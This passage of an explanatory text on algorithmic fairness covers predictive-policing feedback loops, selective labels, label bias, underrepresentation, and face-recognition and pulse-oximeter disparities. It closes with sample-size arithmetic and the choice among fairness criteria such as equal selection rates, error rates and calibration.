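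The share of red balls is the software's estimate of area A's share of crime. If both areas have the same crime rate, the correct estimate is one half, but in the long run the share settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, Beta(r, b), where r and b are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. An urn that starts with 600 red and 300 black balls, like the records in the example above, will almost certainly settle within a few percentage points of two-thirds red. Even if the officer recorded crime perfectly on every visit for decades, the police would still not learn that the two areas have the same crime rate.

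If the rates differ even slightly, the result is more extreme. With a crime rate of 10% in area A and 11% in area B, the urn eventually sends every patrol to area B, although area B's share in proportion to crime would be about 52%. A visit to area B is slightly more likely to add a ball than a visit to area A, and each ball added for area B makes another visit there more likely.

Residents' reports can add crimes to the records even from areas without patrols, which weakens the feedback loop but doesn't remove it. Ensign and colleagues applied the urn model to two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of daily drug use as the true crime rates. By these estimates, the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols. When the model counted only crimes that police discovered, it sent all patrols there. With equal weight on residents' reports, their formula gives about 60%, which is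 much closer. However, this assumes that residents report crime at the true rate in both areas.

The proposed correction is to discard discovered crimes in proportion to patrols. If 90% of patrols go to area A and 10% to area B, the police discard 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. If the crime rates are equal, recorded crimes then grow at the same rate in both areas, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people they were more likely to sample.

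In the simulations, the corrected urn approached the right share. The researchers also filtered the data going into a copy of PredPol, a commercial policing program, without changing the program. Its predictions had swung wildly from run to run. With the filter, they were still noisy but fluctuated around the right share.

The correction works only if visits uncover the same share of crime in both areas. If officers record 60% of the crimes they could find in area A and 30% in area B, the corrected urn will settle at two-thirds for area A even though the areas have equal crime. The correction removes the feedback loop but leaves the original label bias. To apply the correction, an organisation also needs to know how likely it was to examine each case, which it can log from the start but may struggle to reconstruct later.

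### Outcomes known only for the people selected

A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Similarly, courts see whether defendants reoffend before trial only if a judge releases them. This is the *selective labels* problem. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives an example from child welfare, where some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are known only for the cases that staff chose to investigate. It adds that a decision can change the outcome. A family that gets help after an investigation may do well because of the help, and a model trained on that outcome could wrongly predict that similar families don't need help.

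*Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that prejudiced decisions in the past can produce a model with the opposite prejudice, depending on what the developers train it to predict.

Suppose that, among applicants with the same income, half are careful with money and repay 95% of the time. The other half are careless and repay 75% of the time. The proportions are the same in groups A and B, so the true average is 85% in both. Loan officers can tell the careful from the careless in an interview, but they don't record their impression. They lend to everyone in group A and, out of prejudice, only to the careful applicants in group B. The developers have three ways to use the bank's files:

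| What the model predicts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment, using borrowers only | 85% | 95% |
| The officer's approval, using all applicants | 100% | 50% |
| Repayment, counting refused applicants as failing to repay | 85% | 47.5% |

A model trained only on borrowers favours group B, because its members had to meet a higher standard to get into the data. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. The other two choices carry the officers' prejudice into the model. Reversal is also unfair, because the bank would overestimate group B's ability to repay and lend to people who are likely to default.

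The result holds only if the loan officers have useful information that the files lack, their prejudice takes the form of a stricter or looser standard, and the bank records repayment accurately. Rambachan and Roth note that decisions based on stereotypes might produce a different pattern. The effect may also change direction if the model cannot use group membership. The researchers illustrated the theory with New York police searches from 2008 to 2013, removing some searches from the data to simulate different degrees of bias against Black pedestrians. All three predictions held, but the simulated bias followed the kind of rule the theory assumes, so the exercise is weak evidence of how real police officers behave.

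Selection also distorts testing. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data available for evaluating a new system come from the decision process the system is supposed to improve. A bank can check a model's predictions for past borrowers, but not for applicants the bank rejected.

Statisticians often correct for selection by giving more weight to selected people who resemble those left out. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such methods often fail here, even if the files contain everything the decision-makers knew. One likely reason is that if officers refused every applicant of a certain kind, the data contain no similar borrowers to weight more heavily. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective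 Labels* (2026) examines how much the data can establish about a model's accuracy and fairness. If decision-makers knew more than the files record, the data may narrow the answer only to a range. For an exact answer, the files must account for who was selected, apart from chance, and every kind of person must have had some chance of selection.

New York City assigns judges to bail cases more or less at random, and some judges release a larger share of defendants than others. If one judge released nearly everyone, the people released would closely resemble defendants in general. No judge was that lenient, so Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, extrapolated from judges with high release rates to estimate how all defendants would have behaved if released. They found that a conventional model scored Black defendants 2.5 percentage points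 (8%) higher than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

They then adjusted each input, such as previous convictions, by subtracting the racial difference that remained among defendants with equal potential for misconduct. The new model had no racial gap of this kind, and its mean squared error was 12.1% lower. But it uses race explicitly, which might break US discrimination law. Misconduct in this study includes rearrest, so the method corrects for judges' choices but not for uneven policing.

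Most organisations don't assign decision-makers to cases at random, but some can select a few cases at random. The benefit agency could investigate a random 1% of claims, much as the IRS randomly selects tax returns for its research audits. A bank would find this harder, because each loan made at random risks the bank's money and the borrower's credit record.

### Checks before release

The easiest check is to trace where the labels came from. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* gives consensus recommendations for documenting datasets, which include stating who decided on the labels and how they generated them, and highlighting labels at high risk of bias, for example because individuals had discretion over them. The benefit agency could list what prompted each past investigation, such as a tip-off, a random draw or an investigator's hunch, and count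 each type of prompt by group. If most of group A's cases began with hunches and most of group B's with random draws, the recorded rates aren't comparable. Tracing the labels can reveal this kind of problem but can't measure its size.

Relabelling a random sample of claims can reveal whether the records miss more true cases in one group than in another. The agency would draw, say, 500 claims at random from each group, including claims that nobody had investigated, and have experienced staff examine them without seeing the original result or the claimant's group. In the example above, they would find about 50 true cases in each group, of which the old records contain about 30 in group A and 15 in group B. This gives recording rates of 60% and 30%, each with a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points, so a thousand claims are enough to reveal a gap of this size but not to measure it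 precisely. The method assumes that the reviewers don't share the old investigators' prejudices and that a new examination can uncover what the old one missed. It can't correct court records for undetected crimes, because there are no files on them to re-examine.

An independent source may help show whether records are biased. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe research in Seattle that combined surveys with direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. It found that Black people who delivered drugs were arrested at higher rates than white people who did. Another study compared speeding tickets with actual speeding, estimated from the movement of mobile phones, and found that enforcement differed between neighbourhoods. Such sources also contain errors. For example, people may lie in surveys, and some groups may have more reason to lie than others.

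If no independent source exists, the assessor can still calculate how much hidden error it would take to change a conclusion. Fogliato and colleagues provide formulas for this *sensitivity analysis*. Let h be the assumed number of true cases missing from the records. If the records contain no false cases, then

- the true false negative rate lies between M / (R + h) and (M + h) / (R + h), where R is the number of recorded cases and M is how many of them the model missed;
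- the true false positive rate lies between (W − h) / (N − h) and W / (N − h), where N is the number of people without a recorded case and W is how many of them the model flagged.

The limits are the rates if the model flagged all the hidden cases or none of them. The formulas require h to be no larger than W. In the test of 100 claims at the start, the model missed 6 of the 20 recorded overpayments and flagged 8 of the other 80 claims. If 5 of those 80 were hidden overpayments, the false negative rate would be between 24% and 44%, instead of the 30% measured, and the false positive rate would be between 4% and 10.7%, instead of 10%. An assessor would repeat the calculation for each group and for several values of h.

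A small number of unrecorded reoffenders can change whether a tool appears fair. COMPAS, the reoffending tool, passed a common fairness test, which requires Black and white defendants with the same score to have similar rearrest rates. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that it would fail if the records missed 20 white reoffenders who all scored 8 out of 10, or 30 if they limited how many could share a score. They also built a tool from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. The apparent overestimate would disappear if the records missed 6.9% of white reoffenders and no Black ones.

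These calculations don't show how many reoffenders the records miss. They are most useful when a conclusion holds for every plausible value, or when a relabelled sample or a survey can narrow the range.

### Rubrics in place of raw text

Some labels record only a human judgment, so there is no better version to collect. Developers can instead limit the information the model can use. Isley and colleagues tested this on 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as the truth. They then made biased copies by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of b points, with b ranging from 0 to 2.5.

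The researchers trained one set of models on text embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a document. People can't interpret the individual numbers. For another set, the researchers worked with admissions staff to write a rubric of 396 measures, such as a calculus grade or the strength of a referee's endorsement, and had a language model fill it in for each applicant.

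The embeddings contained far more information about gender than the rubric did. Given one man's application and one woman's, a model using embeddings distinguished them correctly 99.6% of the time. Removing names, pronouns and similar clues reduced this only to 81.3%. A model using the rubric was correct 61.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers also made male and female versions of the same application and compared their predicted scores. For the embedding models, their theory gives an average gap of

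−0.64 + 2b × 0.91,

where 0.91 is how much the switch from female to male raises the predicted probability that the applicant is a man. At b = 2.5, the male version would score about 3.9 points higher. If the programme admitted the top 20% by predicted score, the share of women would fall to almost zero. The rubric models showed virtually no gap at any level of bias, and they selected the most gender-balanced classes with the highest true scores.

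At high levels of bias, the embedding models predicted the biased scores better, while the rubric models predicted the true scores better. A developer who had only the biased scores would have chosen the wrong model.

The study covers one programme, and its main experiment used artificial bias that depended only on gender, which favours the rubric because the rubric leaves gender out. The researchers also tested a bias in favour of applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric includes degree subject, so the rubric models learned to reward those subjects. They still admitted more women than the embedding models did, but as the bias grew, the true quality of the class they admitted fell, eventually below that of the class the embedding models admitted. Comparing male and female versions of the same application would not have revealed the problem,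 because the rubric models still scored them almost identically.

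## Groups with too little data

A model can fail a group that barely appears in its training data, even when the labels are accurate. The housing-benefit agency's sample comes mostly from cities, so its model learns little about rural claimants. This problem is called *underrepresentation*, which means that a group has too few cases, or cases of too poor quality, for reliable training or testing. Kulkarni and Visweswaran describe a genetic reference database that included so few people of African ancestry that harmless gene variants were misclassified as causes of a heart-muscle disease.

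In testing, the precision of a group's error rate depends on the number of cases from that group rather than their share of the sample. Organisations often check representation by comparing a group's share of the sample with its share of all claimants. If 2% of claimants are refugees, a sample of 5,000 claims with the same share contains only 100 refugees, while a sample of 200,000 with half that share contains 2,000. Shares matter in training, because a single model that cannot fit everyone will tend to fit the largest group, whose errors contribute most to the total.

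### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how a model's error falls as the training data grow. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, fit a separate curve for each group *a*:

error = α · n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of training cases from the group, α describes how large the avoidable error is, β describes how fast it shrinks as n grows, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. α, β and δ can all differ between groups.

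Suppose the benefit model is wrong about 20% of rural claimants and 20% of self-employed claimants. The sample has 400 rural claims, and the error rate for n rural claims is 2/√n + 10%, so collecting four times as many would reduce it to 15%. The sample has 10,000 claims from self-employed people, for whom the error rate is 2/√n + 18%, so collecting four times as many would reduce it only to 19%. The remaining error may arise because self-employed people's income changes every month and the claim form asks only for a yearly figure. The agency should collect more rural claims and ask self-employed claimants a better question about their income.

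To estimate the curves, developers train the model on random subsets of the data, say an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of it, and measure each group's error on the same test cases. They repeat this with new subsets and fit the formula to the averages. Chen and colleagues warn that the floor is hard to estimate, because at realistic sample sizes most of the error tends to be the part that shrinks as data is added.

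### Splitting a group's error into parts

The floor can be high for two reasons, so Chen and colleagues also divide each group's expected error into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

*Noise* is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the same features, because people with identical records have different outcomes. *Bias*, in the statistical sense rather than the sense of prejudice, is the error that arises when the model's typical prediction differs from that of the best rule. *Variance* is the error that comes from training on one random sample rather than another. (For yes-or-no predictions, the formula weights the parts, since a model trained on a particular sample is sometimes right where the typical prediction is wrong.) The gap between two groups is the absolute value of the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance.

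| Part of the error | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Predictions change when developers retrain on another random sample, and the learning curve is still falling | More cases from the group |
| Bias | A more flexible model makes fewer errors on the group | A different type of model |
| Noise | Neither more cases nor a more flexible model helps | Features that distinguish the group's members better |

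Developers can estimate variance by retraining, but separating noise from bias is difficult when there are many features. Comparing two models on the same data helps, because the noise is the same for both and cancels out.

If the data are noisier for one group than for another, a model can be equally accurate for both only if it gets new information or is less accurate than it could be for at least one of them. Many technical methods for making models fair do the latter. Chen and colleagues argue that developers should first find out whether more data or better features would close the gap in accuracy.

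They tried this on US census records, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000. The model missed 44.8% of the women and 38.8% of the men who did. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut this gap by 40%, and the fitted curves suggest it would level off at about 4 percentage points. But the model wrongly predicted a high income for 11.1% of lower-earning men and 3.3% of lower-earning women, and the curves suggest this gap of about 8 points would remain even with unlimited data.

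The researchers then looked for the group with the widest gap. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, the figures were 54.3% and 46.1%. "Manager" may be too broad a category to predict women's pay. If so, a more detailed job title would help more than additional rows of data. In preliminary tests, training a separate model for each sex made the predictions worse for both, because each model had fewer people to learn from.

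A group's share of the data can be a poor guide to its error rate. In a second test, a model used doctors' and nurses' notes to predict deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and white patients made up 70.8%. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, though some of this variation may be due to chance because the whole dataset included only about 570 Asian patients. In a third test, which predicted book ratings from reviews, the error was larger for books by women, and the researchers estimate that collecting more reviews of women's books could eliminate the gap.

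### Face recognition

The best-known evidence on underrepresentation is Gender Shades, the 2018 study of gender classifiers described earlier, which tested them on photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. In two photograph collections that developers commonly used for testing, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so a product could score well on either collection and still fail for many darker-skinned women.

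Police and border agencies use face recognition for a different task, identifying people. In 2019 NIST, the US standards institute, reported that most face recognition algorithms performed differently across demographic groups. NIST still tests these algorithms, and its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes a test in which they search for 654,431 people in a gallery of about 728,000 border-crossing photographs. A false positive is a match between somebody who is not in the gallery and a person who is.

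The examples include a false positive rate about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women, and a rate about 19 times higher for West African women. In another example, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. These ratios partly depend on the gallery, because an algorithm has more chances of a false match if the gallery contains more people of the same group. But the gallery has only 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, and fewer West African women than either, so its composition can't explain most of the difference. A buyer can probably avoid much of the problem by choosing a better algorithm.

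More training photographs would address only some of the errors. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* says that false positives occur even with good photographs, and that underrepresentation in the training data can make them more common for some groups. Failures to recognise the same person in two photographs depend heavily on image quality. For example, a camera may underexpose dark skin, or capture a very tall person's face at an angle because nobody adjusted it. An agency would have to fix those errors by improving its lighting and cameras.

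The UK's National Physical Laboratory, in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), tested the software that British police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. It photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images. At a match threshold of 0.8, searches for people who were not among those images produced a false match for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false match, but the share of correct identifications fell to 91.9% overall and 86.9% for Black subjects.

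This software dates from 2020, and its maker has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police forces successfully lobbied to use the system, despite its known bias, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

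The same laboratory tested another algorithm on the same volunteers for the Home Office's new matching service. According to the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025), the algorithm made no errors for any group within a certain range of thresholds. Outside that range, accuracy differed between groups. At one much stricter threshold, it correctly identified 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women. A developer who promises equal performance should therefore specify the threshold, and the police should keep to it.

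### A device that misreads one group

A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen from light passing through a patient's finger. Skin characteristics affect this measurement, and Kulkarni and Visweswaran describe a systematic racial bias in the readings. In a 2020 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared readings with blood samples taken at almost the same time. When the oximeter showed a reassuring 92% to 96%, the blood sample showed oxygen saturation below 88% in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients.

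Collecting more readings from Black patients doesn't correct this, because the problem is the accuracy of the readings, not their number. If the device reads three points too high for a group, the average of 100,000 readings will also be three points too high. A model trained on these readings may reproduce the error, and if the hospital also uses the device's readings to define low oxygen, its tests of the model will not reveal the problem.

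The hospital needs a better measurement for at least a sample of patients. It can compare the device's readings with blood tests across skin tones, then correct the readings or replace the device. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2013 guidance accepted studies of such devices with as few as ten people. In draft guidance of January 2025, the agency proposed that manufacturers compare readings with blood samples from at least 150 people across the range of skin tones. The larger number makes a difference between groups easier to detect, but detecting it at all requires the blood samples.

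### How much underrepresentation matters

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) challenge the common view that underrepresentation in training data is a main cause of unfair models. They used seven public datasets, one of them with two different groupings, and made controlled changes to the training data while leaving the test data unchanged. In some runs they removed part or all of the disadvantaged group. In others they kept the group but changed some of its positive labels to negative.

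The table shows the gap in true positive rate, the share of positive cases that the model identifies correctly. A larger number is worse for the disadvantaged group.

| Prediction and disadvantaged group | Original data | Whole group removed | 20% of its positive labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women | 8 points | 21 | 21 |
| High income, unmarried people | 36 | 29 | 43 |
| No reoffending, Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 21 |
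| Low violent crime, communities grouped by ethnicity | 33 | 28 | 39 |
| Employment, non-white people | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Good credit risk, people aged 25 or under | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| Chest disease, women | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Skin tumour, people with very dark skin | 9 | 11 | 16 |

Removing the whole group from the training data significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight comparisons, and removing 80% of the group made almost no difference in any. Flipping a fifth of women's positive income labels did as much harm as removing all women from the data.

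Flipped labels do the most damage when other features reveal who belongs to the group, because the model can then learn to score its members lower. Ceccon and colleagues measured how well the features reveal membership by training a second model to predict it. That model ranked a randomly chosen man and woman correctly 93% of the time in the income data, but the figure was only 68% for ethnicity in the employment data. When they flipped all the positive labels of the disadvantaged group, the gap grew to 55 points for women in the income data but only 9 in the employment data.

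These results don't contradict the evidence on faces. If income depends on education and hours worked in roughly the same way for men and women, a model can learn the relationship from men alone and apply it to women. Additional women would then add little. Two people with similar education look much the same in a table of census data, but an algorithm that has learned to distinguish European faces has not necessarily learned to distinguish East Asian ones. Most of the eight comparisons use tables, and the main results for those come from logistic regression, a simple model that has few patterns to learn. (The researchers report similar results for two other standard methods.)

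Some of the comparisons are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. The gap in the crime and credit data varied by 7 to 14 points between repetitions of the experiment. This imprecision matters most for the study's boldest suggestion, that with slightly biased labels it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of training. With 20% of positive labels flipped, leaving the group out narrowed the gap in six of eight comparisons, but the change was clearly larger than its variation only for unmarried people.

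The study gives good reason to check labels before spending money on more cases, but only weak reason to stop collecting cases. Its researchers urge developers not to use it to justify neglecting inclusion. They advise developers to reserve good data on a group mainly for testing when such data are scarce. Developers can check whether that advice suits a particular system with a learning curve, which shows what the group would lose if its cases moved from the training set to the test set.

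The researchers turned their findings into a *data bias profile*, which describes a dataset with three numbers:

- The share of the advantaged group minus the share of the disadvantaged group.
- How much better the model separates positive from negative cases in the advantaged group, which is meant to reveal label bias.
- How accurately the other features predict group membership.

In tests with artificially damaged data, each number generally changed with the problem it was meant to measure and stayed fairly stable otherwise, although the second barely changed for COMPAS, the reoffending tool. The profile has no thresholds for deciding when a number is too high. Its first number measures only a group's share of the data, so it would be the same for 100 refugees in 5,000 claims as for 2,000 in 100,000. The second is the hardest to interpret, because it doesn't distinguish a model that separates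 cases poorly in one group because of biased labels from one that does so because the features describe that group less well. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased data from data that accurately record a difference between groups. A high value for the second number is a reason to relabel a sample, as described earlier.

### Deciding whose data to collect

Ordinary learning curves require enough data to train the model several times. AEquity, the tool that earlier compared targets for predicting health needs, can also estimate from a small sample which group needs more data. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, describe the procedure:

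1. Take a small sample with equal numbers from each group.
2. For each group, train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record and then tries to reconstruct it, on increasing numbers of cases.
3. Plot the reconstruction error against the number of cases and calculate a score from the curvature. A higher score means that the group is harder to learn and needs more or better data.
4. Calculate the score again for the groups combined.

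If the combined score is lower than each group's own score, developers should collect the same number of examples from each group. If it is higher, the groups differ in kind, and developers should concentrate on collecting from the one with the higher score.

The researchers used 1,024 chest X-rays, half of them from Black patients, to decide how to assemble a training set of 30,000. They measured accuracy by how often a model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with a condition than to one without it. With one type of network, following the tool's advice reduced the accuracy gap between Black and white patients by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the condition. For partial lung collapse, accuracy rose for both groups, from 64% to 69% for Black patients and from 69% to 70% for white patients. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the gap shrank but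 accuracy fell by 4 points for both groups.

The benefits were much smaller with a larger and more accurate network. For four of the nine conditions, the tool recommended the mix of patients already in the hospital data, so nothing changed. The widest gap, for collapsed lungs, narrowed from 7.4 points to 7.0, and accuracy again fell slightly for both groups. The clearest improvement was for pneumonia, where accuracy rose from 77.1% to 78.4% for Black patients and stayed the same for white patients.

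In a third application, which used a US health survey to predict deaths, the researchers report up to 80% less bias. However, they prioritised data on Black people when, under their own rule, they should have collected more on White people, who had the higher published score (7.0 against 6.6). AEquity is a promising way to plan data collection, but developers who use it should still measure the final model's accuracy for each group, not just the gap between groups.

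### How many test cases are enough

A group can also have too few cases for anyone to measure how well the model works for it. The usual 95% margin of error for an error rate p, measured on n cases, is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

An error rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way when measured on 100 cases, and about 2 points when measured on 1,000. These counts include only the cases used to calculate the rate. A false negative rate, for example, is calculated only from people who have the outcome, so if 10% of claimants in a group were overpaid, a test with 1,000 claimants from that group has only 100 cases for measuring it.

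Comparing two groups takes more, because both rates are uncertain. The number of relevant cases needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance (its power) of detecting the difference if it exists. To detect a difference between error rates of 10% and 15%, an assessor needs about 680 relevant cases per group. With 100 per group, the test would miss this difference about four times in five. To detect a difference between 10% and 12.5%, the assessor needs about 2,500 per group. A very large majority group reduces the number needed from the smaller group, but only to a point. For the comparison of 10% and 15%, the assessor would still need about 400 cases from the smaller group even if they knew the majority group's 10% rate exactly.

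Both formulas assume independent cases, and several records of one person are not independent. The police face recognition test ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the gallery, and about 590 of them must have been for the 60 Black women. If those searches were independent, the standard error of the 9.9% false positive rate would be about 1.2 points. The laboratory reports 2.6 points, probably because software that fails on one photograph of a person tends to fail on other photographs of the same person. The searches were therefore about as informative as 130 independent ones, and the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 15%.

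A test that finds no errors has the same limitation. A rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the error rate at 3 divided by the number of people tested, so if none of 60 people experiences an error, the rate in the population could still be as high as 5%. Within the recommended thresholds, the Home Office's new algorithm made no errors for the 60 Black women in the test. This is encouraging but doesn't establish that it will make none for the thousands of Black women the police might search for. The test photographs were also mostly of good quality, unlike many images from crime scenes.

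A finding of "no significant difference" is easy to misread, because it may only mean that the test was too small to detect one. The laboratory considers a system equitable if, among other possible grounds, the variation between groups is not statistically significant, a criterion that is easier to meet with a smaller test. At a threshold of 0.85, the older police software produced false matches for 1.2% of Black women and no white people, but the laboratory judged the variation too small to assess as significant. Assessors should decide in advance how large a gap would matter, then report whether the test could have detected it.

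### Small and overlapping groups

The number of cases falls quickly where groups overlap. Suppose the benefit agency tests its model on 10,000 claims, 10% of which have a recorded overpayment, and the model misses 10% of those overpayments in every group.

| Group | Claims | Recorded overpayments | Plausible range for the false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 1,000 | 8% to 12% |
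| Disabled claimants | 2,000 | 200 | 6% to 14% |
| Disabled women under 25 | 100 | 10 | 2% to 40% |

(The last range comes from Wilson's formula, which works better for small samples.) The test provides almost no information about disabled women under 25, even if it includes them in exactly the right proportion. The results for disabled people or women as a whole can't supply that information. In the police test, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women, much higher than the rates for Black people (5.5%) and women (3.8%) overall.

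An agency also cannot test every combination of characteristics. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and disability status make 80 groups. At 680 relevant cases per group, the agency would need over 54,000. If it compared all 80 groups with the average, it could also expect about four false alarms at the usual 5% significance level. It would do better to choose beforehand a few combinations that a known mechanism might harm, such as a form that young disabled people often fill in wrongly.

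For those groups, the agency can select a fixed number of test cases instead of a proportional share, and weight the results when it calculates the overall rate. It can also combine several years of claims or share a test set with other agencies, if the claims and recording practices are similar. If a group is still too small, the agency should report it as untested. In a comparison of iris recognition algorithms, for example, NIST leaves out races, sexes and eye colours that are too rare in its test data. This avoids misleading figures, but a buyer who looks only at the fairness score could assume the score covers everyone.

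### When nobody has recorded the characteristic

All these tests require knowing who belongs to which group. Many organisations don't record ethnicity or disability, and Kulkarni and Visweswaran note that race may be missing or wrong in health records. Where the law permits using such data, an organisation has three main options.

The agency can ask people to volunteer the information. Their answers are usually the most accurate data available, but people who answer may differ from those who don't. In one survey that Kulkarni and Visweswaran cite, 64% of patients from racial and ethnic minorities were comfortable with their medical data being used to train AI. Suppose the benefit model wrongly flags 100 of 1,000 disabled claimants who received the correct amount. If half of the 900 others disclose their disability but only a quarter of the 100 flagged do, the agency will see 25 wrong flags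 among 475 people, or about 5%, when the true rate is 10%. Asking before the model scores anyone reduces this risk. The agency can also compare how often the model flags people who answered and people who didn't, since it has scores for both.

A trusted third party, such as a national statistics office, may already hold characteristics such as ethnicity. The agency sends the office its predictions and outcomes, and the office links them to its own records and returns only the error rates for each group, so the agency never learns anybody's ethnicity. But linking fails more often for people who have moved recently or whose names have several spellings, so the results may leave out many migrants. The office may also withhold figures for small groups to protect their privacy. And because the agency doesn't know who belongs to each group, it can't read the files of a group's wrongly flagged members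 to find out what went wrong.

The third option is statistical inference, which the tax audit study used to estimate race. A common version combines surname and area by Bayes' rule:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group).

This assumes that, within a group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. The assessor then counts each person in every group, weighted by their probability of belonging to it. Someone with a 70% probability of belonging to group A counts as 0.7 of a case in A's error rate.

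Inferring people's group membership usually misclassifies some of them, which makes the groups look more alike. Suppose the true error rates are 20% for group A and 10% for group B. If 20% of the people counted as A really belong to B, and 10% of those counted as B belong to A, the measured rates will be 18% and 11%, a gap of 7 points instead of 10. This assumes that misclassified people experience the typical error rate for their true group. That may not hold if the model being tested also uses addresses, and the measured gap can then be too large or too small. This is a good reason to report a range, as the tax researchers did, instead of a single figure.

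Some proxies work only in some places. NIST uses country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity, so it restricts its test to countries with little recent migration from other continents, which excludes France, the UK and the US. Names and addresses reveal little about disability or sexual orientation, so an organisation that wants to test for those will generally have to ask people.

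## Turning a fairness goal into a testable measure

Once an agency knows or can estimate who belongs to each group, it can compare the groups on many measures. The groups will match exactly on few of these measures, so the agency needs a fairness criterion to decide which differences matter. "Treat both groups equally" is too vague to test because several formulas fit the phrase, and a system can pass one and fail another.

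### Five measures and what they are for

For example, an agency might use a model to check 100 housing-benefit claims from each of two groups. The model gives each claim a probability of overpayment, and the agency flags the claims with high probabilities.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with a recorded overpayment | 50 | 20 |
| Claims that the model flags | 50 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 35 | 14 |
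| Wrong flags | 15 | 6 |
| Score of each flagged claim | 70% | 70% |
| Score of each other claim | 30% | 7.5% |

In the formulas below, Ŷ = 1 means the model flags the claim, Y = 1 means the claim has a recorded overpayment, R is the score and G is the group.

- The selection rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | G), is the share of the group that the model flags: 50% for A and 20% for B.
- The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G), is 15 / 50 = 30% for A and 6 / 80 = 7.5% for B.
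- The false negative rate, P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G), is 30% for both groups.
- Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flags that are correct, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G). It is 70% for both groups.
- Calibration concerns P(Y = 1 | R = r, G), the share of people with score r who have the outcome. It should be the same in each group for every score, and in stricter versions it should also equal the score. The model meets the stricter version, since 6 of the 80 group B claims with a score of 7.5% have an overpayment.

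This model therefore satisfies three fairness criteria and fails two. The names of these criteria vary between texts. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), a European technical report on bias, covers demographic parity (equal selection rates), predictive equality (equal false positive rates), equality of opportunity (equal false negative rates) and equalized odds (both error rates equal).

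Equal selection rates spread opportunities or burdens evenly across groups, whatever the records show about each group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers this hard to justify for predicting reoffending but well suited to hiring and admissions, where an organisation may want, or be legally required, to take equal proportions of each group. The criterion also has some appeal when nobody trusts the labels, because it is the only one of the five that doesn't use them. But this also means an agency could choose group A's claims carefully and group B's at random, and still pass if it selected both at the same rate.

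US employment regulators use a rough version of this criterion, the four-fifths rule. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's, they generally treat this as evidence of disparate impact, meaning that a neutral practice harms a protected group disproportionately, whatever the intent. An employer that shortlists 60% of men and 45% of women has a ratio of 45 / 60 = 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold. The result depends on which outcome is counted. If an agency investigates 20% of disabled claimants and 10% of others, the shares not investigated are 80% and 90%. The ratio of those shares is 0.89, which is above the threshold, but disabled claimants are twice as likely to be investigated.

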